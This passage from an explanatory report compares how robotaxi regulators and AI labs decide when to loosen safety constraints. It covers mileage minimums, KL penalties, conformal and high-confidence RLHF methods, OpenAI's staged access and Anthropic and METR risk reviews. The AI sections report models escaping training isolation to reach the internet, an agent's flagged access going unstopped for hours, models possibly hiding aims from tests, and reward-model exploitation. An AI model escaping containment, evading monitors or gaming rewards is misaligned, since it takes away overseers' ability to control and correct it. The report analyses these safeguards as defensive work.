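Restarting the count after each failure would turn the minimum into a performance threshold. Suppose a company had to complete 50,000 miles in a row without a crash, and honestly counted every crash that its safety driver prevented. With the human rate of 190 crashes per 100 million miles as the standard, the results would be:

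| Crash rate without a safety driver | Chance of passing on the first attempt | Average miles needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 91% | 52,000 |
| 10 times as high | 39% | 83,000 |
| 100 times as high | Less than 0.01% | 70 million |

The restart would keep extremely dangerous cars off the road, but it would hardly delay a car that crashes ten times as often as human drivers, because such a car would soon have a crash-free run by chance. Certifying that a car crashes no more often than human drivers would take about 1.6 million crash-free miles in a single test of one software version, which is 32 times California's minimum.

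The software is unlikely to stay the same for even 50,000 miles. The DMV records the version at the time of application, but says that versions change regularly and calls the record a "marker in time". The testing rules require 25,000 new miles after certain changes, but not after a software update. A company can therefore drive most of its qualifying miles with one version and remove the driver after switching to another.

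A mileage minimum still has the advantages of any fixed waiting period, and it also requires the company to collect local data. Tesla has logged 562 miles, about 1% of what it needs for a driverless testing permit no matter how good its software is.

The minimum does not limit what a company does after it gets the permit. Suppose a company has driven 100,000 miles without a fatal crash, and its engineers started with 90% confidence, as in the earlier example. The chance of a fatal crash over the next 100,000 miles is at most 2.6%, but a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover that distance in one day. Under the bootstrapping proposal, the company would start with far fewer cars.

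### Crash rates without a driver

Once the safety driver is gone, researchers can count real crashes without guessing what the driver prevented. In a peer-reviewed study published in 2025, Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, driven through January of that year, with human driving in similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same cities. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction came from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes.

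The study is much stronger evidence than a disengagement count because it measures real outcomes, with no safety driver there to prevent them. But it covers many software versions and comes from the company that operates the cars. It also covers too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At national rates, human drivers would cause about 44 reported injuries but only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have a 54% chance of covering that distance without a death.

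This evidence also could not have justified the first release, because Waymo had to remove the drivers to collect it. It can justify expanding an existing service, as long as the new roads and software resemble the old ones.

### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco when California withdrew its permission in 2023. The federal road safety agency had already opened an investigation in December 2022 into Cruise cars that had become stuck on public roads. Companies did not then have to report such events to the DMV, and California DMV cites the investigation in explaining why the new rules require them to.

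On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the company had at first shown officials a video that ended before the taxi dragged her.

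The DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver, in effect restoring the constraint that Cruise had removed. It acted after one severe event, without waiting for crash statistics to show a problem. A monitor that only counted crashes would have recorded a single collision, which another driver had started. What the taxi did next was more dangerous, and officials needed the full video to see it. Any release rule that relies on a company's own reports could miss danger in the same way.

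The 2026 rules give officials more ways to tighten the constraint. They can reduce the number of cars, shrink the area, shorten the hours, exclude certain weather, or require a safety driver under certain conditions. If they find an imminent hazard, they must act at once. Otherwise, they must give 15 days' notice before suspending or revoking a testing permit.

The company submits data on how it has fixed the problem, and the DMV lifts the restriction once it is satisfied. The rules don't require a new mileage minimum or a new test, even though the fix may have changed the software. A company that loses its permission after 10 million miles could therefore return to driverless operation with a new version that has driven very few miles.

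## Language models: distance from a reference model and staged access

Companies that train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, also have to decide when to loosen the models' constraints. A language model is a policy whose situation is a prompt and whose action is a response, and it assigns a probability to every possible response. Companies first train the model to imitate text and then improve it by reinforcement learning. During the second phase, one common constraint keeps the model's responses close to those of an earlier model. Another limits which systems the model can reach, such as the internet or the company's source code.

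### The KL penalty

The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from pairs of responses which one people prefer. It copies their judgement imperfectly. If it slightly overrates confident answers, reinforcement learning will push the language model towards confident nonsense. The usual remedy, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* explains, is to subtract a penalty when the model moves away from a frozen reference model, typically the version that existed before reinforcement learning began:

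adjusted reward = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model assign to that response. If the new model is twice as likely as the reference model to give the response, the penalty is 0.69β. The average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical. Engineers loosen the constraint by lowering β.

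The policy with the highest adjusted reward is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means that the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. A response that the reference almost never gives therefore needs a very large reward to become common. Suppose the reference gives a nonsensical response once in a million times, and a flaw in the reward model scores it 5 when every other response scores 1. Training that reaches the best policy would produce these results:

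| β | How often the model gives the nonsensical response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% |
| 0.4 | 2.2% |
| 0.3 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% |

The table also shows a danger of lowering β on a schedule. The model looks almost unaffected by the flaw at β = 0.4, but by 0.2 the flaw dominates its behavior.

The penalty measures distance from the reference model, which is only loosely related to harm. If the reference fails in 0.1% of responses, a new model with a KL divergence of 1 could fail in up to 22% of them, while another model at the same distance might differ only in tone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper on this method, describes an accident in which a model became more harmful. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward overnight. The model kept writing fluent text, but it learned to produce the sexually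 explicit content that human raters had been told to score lowest.

### Fixed, decaying and adaptive coefficients

The simplest choice is to keep β constant throughout training. A planned decay lowers it along a curve and is a fixed schedule like those for fading a shield. Ziegler and colleagues also used a controller that adjusts β to hold the KL divergence near a target:

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

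new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

If the target is 6 and the measured divergence is 9, e would be 0.5, so the limit reduces it to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that pace β takes 35 updates to double. The controller adjusts β to reach the target distance, but engineers still have to guess which distance is safe.

Several training recipes from 2025 weaken the penalty or drop it. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) omits it for models that learn to reason at length, because such models move far from their starting point anyway. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. A program can check mathematical answers, which makes the reward harder to exploit than a reward model's score, although a model may still pass the check without solving the problem.

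Other recipes keep the penalty but update the reference model during training. The training of R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), used a β of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) also resets the reference periodically so that long training runs can keep making progress. Each reset returns the penalty to zero, so the penalty does not limit the model's total distance from the original reference. If a response doubles in probability between resets, it will be 1,024 times as likely after ten such periods, but its penalty will never exceed 0.69β. Hamm and Zhang's current-version anchor has the same weakness.

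All these recipes choose β, or the timing of resets, for the sake of performance. None of them starts from a tolerance for harm.

### Choosing the distance from a stated risk

In *Conformal Policy Control*, people state the tolerance first, and a program then works out how far the new policy may move. It limits the ratio of new to old probabilities with a cap c:

constrained probability of action a ∝ min(π_new(a), c × π_safe(a))

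The method has five steps:

1. Run a policy whose expected loss is known to be within the tolerance ε, and record its actions and their losses. Loss here means the same as cost, so it can again be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
2. Use some of the records to train a new policy by any method, and keep the rest for calibration.
3. Start with a cap so low that the constrained policy equals the safe one, and raise it in small steps. At each step, estimate the constrained policy's expected loss from the calibration records by importance weighting. Add an allowance for the next action, on the assumption that it will have the worst possible loss.
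4. Stop when the total exceeds ε, and keep the last cap that passed.
5. In use, draw an action from the new policy and accept it with probability min(1, c × π_safe/π_new). Repeat until one is accepted.

Suppose a policy chooses among three actions. Action A never fails, B fails 1% of the time and C fails 20% of the time. The safe policy chooses them with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the new policy with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%.

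| Cap | A | B | C | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (same as the safe policy) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 3% | 0.97% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 3.8% |
| None | 20% | 30% | 50% | 10.3% |

With a tolerance of 1% and unlimited data, the program would set the cap just above 1. It would then accept the new policy's proposals of action C only about 2% of the time.

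The program works upwards from the safe policy and accepts a cap only if every lower one has also passed. If it started with the loosest cap and stopped at the first one that looked safe, a lucky estimate could end the search at a cap that is too loose.

The method can't show that a new kind of action is safe. If the safe policy never takes a shortcut, the shortcut's probability is capped at c × 0 = 0, so the constrained policy never takes it either. This avoids the error in the earlier reweighting example, where missing data made a blocked shortcut look harmless.

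The theorem behind the method states that

expected loss ≤ ε + max(ε, B − ε) × s

B is the largest possible loss, and s measures the relative change in the chosen cap if one calibration record were different. With ε = 1%, B = 1 and s = 2%, the bound is about 3%, three times the tolerance. The theorem also requires exact weights, which take too long to compute. The program instead treats all earlier policies as a single mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the version people would run.

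The researchers tested the approach on three problems:

- **Medical answers.** A program removed claims from a chatbot's answers if its confidence in them was below a threshold. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. A stricter threshold can increase this share by removing true claims, which breaks an assumption of earlier methods. A generalised version of one of them kept the share at or below every target tested, and it retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. This experiment adjusted a filter on the answers and left the policy alone.
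- **Choosing training data.** A learner picked records from three data sets to improve its predictions, with some records artificially marked as off limits. The cap held violations at the 20% target. In some cases the learner's predictions were also more accurate than without the cap.
- **Designing sequences.** A small language model searched for high-scoring sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. With tolerances above 60%, it did slightly better than the uncapped model, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

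These results show that a cap can save effort as well as prevent violations. But tolerances of 20% and 60% suit problems in which a violation wastes one attempt, and results at those levels give little evidence of how the method would perform at 1% or below.

### Average loss and high confidence

*Conformal Policy Control* limits the average loss over all the calibration data the program might have received. A certificate limits the chance that the released policy is over the tolerance. Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose two methods each run many times on fresh data, with a tolerance of 1%:

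| Failure rates of the policies returned | Average failure rate | Share of policies over 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% in half of runs, 1.8% in the other half | 0.95% | 50% |
| 0.5% in 95% of runs, 50% in the other 5% | 3.0% | 5% |

The first method satisfies the average guarantee, although half of its policies exceed the tolerance. The second meets the standard for a certificate with a 5% chance of error, but its rare mistakes are severe enough to triple the average.

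An average guarantee needs less data than a certificate at 95% confidence. With n equally weighted calibration records, the allowance for the next action is 1/(n + 1), so 99 clean records are enough for a tolerance of 1%, while the certificate needs 299. The average guarantee also implies a weak bound for single policies. If the expected failure rate is at most 1%, the chance that a given policy fails at least 20% of the time is at most 5%.

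The guarantee a team needs depends on how often it makes the decision. A company that calibrates hundreds of separate systems can reasonably care about the average, but a team that removes a constraint from one policy once has more reason to want a certificate, because it has no other runs to offset a bad one.

HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, aims for high confidence. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, both from human comparisons. The language model then maximises reward while it stays close to the reference and meets a deliberately strict limit on cost:

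average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

The extra term compensates for checking the same data many times during training, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. The model must then pass a Seldonian test, which uses held-out prompts to compare an upper confidence bound on the average cost with the limit.

Suppose the limit is 0, the candidate model's average cost is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 2. With 100 test prompts, the 95% upper bound is about 0.03 and the candidate fails. With 400 prompts and the same average, the bound is about −0.14 and the candidate passes. In experiments with three language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability and could improve both harmlessness and helpfulness compared with earlier methods.

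However, the high confidence applies only to the average cost. A model that gives mostly mild responses and a few terrible ones can have the same average cost as one that is slightly rude throughout. The bound uses Student's t-test, which is only approximate unless the average is normally distributed, and a few rare, very high costs can make the bound too optimistic. Comparisons also determine only the differences between costs, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the training data equally well. People therefore have to label a sample of responses to find out what rate of harmful responses a limit of 0 corresponds to.

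### Access in three stages

Ratio caps and cost limits change which responses a model is likely to give, but they do not limit the effects of those responses. When a language model acts as an agent, running programs and using websites, companies also restrict which systems it can access.

OpenAI tightened these restrictions in 2026 after models escaped isolation. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In October it ended internet access during the training of frontier models, its most advanced systems, as Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

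OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out three stages of access. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises them:

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees' everyday work, outside isolation | The model's own training to behave as intended, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
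| Release | People and organisations outside the company | The same training and classifiers, plus investigations after the event |

A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. An internal advisory group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

In the research stage, OpenAI relies on isolation because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It has its strongest models repeatedly try to break through the barriers so that engineers can find the gaps first. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also use a central control system to stop a research job's output within 35 seconds, and the output also stops if that system fails.

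Being able to stop a job quickly is of little use if nobody orders the stop. In one September case, monitoring flagged an agent's internet access within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two more barriers.

Staff use brings a large increase in access. According to 日本時事新聞, the model can then reach the internet and OpenAI's internal messages, source code and parts of its infrastructure. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model would behave. Like Waymo's simulations of safety-driver takeovers, these replays depend on how realistic the reconstruction is.

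Staff use then provides evidence for the release decision, much as a first volunteer does for the rest of a dose group. But even extensive staff use can't rule out many serious failures after public release. If employees complete a million sessions with a frozen model and there are no detected serious failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three in a million. If the public starts 100 million sessions a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 300 serious failures a day. The calculation assumes that monitoring catches every failure and that the public uses the model as employees do, but some outsiders will try to make it cause harm.

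### Capability thresholds and safety cases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a policy from April 2025 that the company began to rewrite in August 2026, tightens a constraint when a language model scores high on a dangerous ability, whereas the thresholds for robots loosen a constraint after a good score. If a language model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, the same requirement applies during development. The advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations.

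Developers may leave a safeguard off a language model because testers failed to bring out an ability it has, so a cautious team would act on the upper bound of the capability score. The measurement error is different for robots, where a chance run of clean episodes may lead a team to remove the shield too early.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that every frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documents before it continues. Ideally these would amount to safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that California now requires for driverless cars. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that a safety case for AI can yet be as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities appear unpredictably as models improve. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations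 of misbehaviour. Requiring a document before each run would at least create a regular point at which someone has to justify going on, which a months-long run might otherwise lack.

### An outside assessment

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a similar kind of argument. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main claims in words where a certificate would give a bound. One claim is that severe misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what the developers intend, is "very unlikely" to be present throughout a model without anyone knowing. Four arguments support this claim. The arguments from experience with earlier models and from tests of the current models' behaviour each conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely". The arguments from experiments with deliberately harmful training and from how the current models were trained each conclude that it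 is "somewhat unlikely".

How well the four arguments support the conclusion "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. If a model could hide its aims from the behavioural tests, earlier models might have done so too, and two of the arguments would both fail. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, assessed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.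 After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The reason for their agreement matters when deciding whether to loosen constraints later. If a robot is safe only because it moves slowly, its safety record does not justify raising the speed limit. Similarly, an argument that models are safe because their abilities are limited stops holding as they improve, even if nothing else about them changes.

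The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Other METR reviews show the same gap between a conclusion and its evidence. In May, METR (2026) assessed a claim in an earlier Anthropic report that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that appeared after the report. The report relied on a survey of model use that had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

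By November, the experts disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had reached a performance threshold, which is usually easy to settle once the score is known. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors again found the risk low, but thought July's models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check which reading is best.

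### Where statistics end and judgement begins

| Criterion | Basis |
|---|---|
| Fixed or decaying KL coefficient | Engineers' judgement and trial runs |
| Adaptive KL coefficient | Measured distance from the reference, with a target set by judgement |
| *Conformal Policy Control* | Statistical limit on average loss |
| HC-RLHF | Statistical test of an average cost score |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Test results interpreted by experts |
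| OpenAI's reviews between stages | Expert judgement, informed by tests and monitoring |
| Safety cases and Anthropic's risk report | Expert judgement about many kinds of evidence |
| METR's reviews | Independent expert judgement |

The two statistical methods also depend on people to judge that the first policy is safe, decide which responses count as harmful and set how much harm is acceptable. Once those choices are fixed, though, anyone with the data can repeat the calculation and get the same answer.

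Companies rely on judgement to assess catastrophic risks partly because they have no failures to count and cannot run trials until one happens. They can still test for warning signs, such as a model's attempts to get around a restriction, and decide before a review how many would block the next stage. Reviewers would then have less freedom to explain away a bad result when a release date is close.
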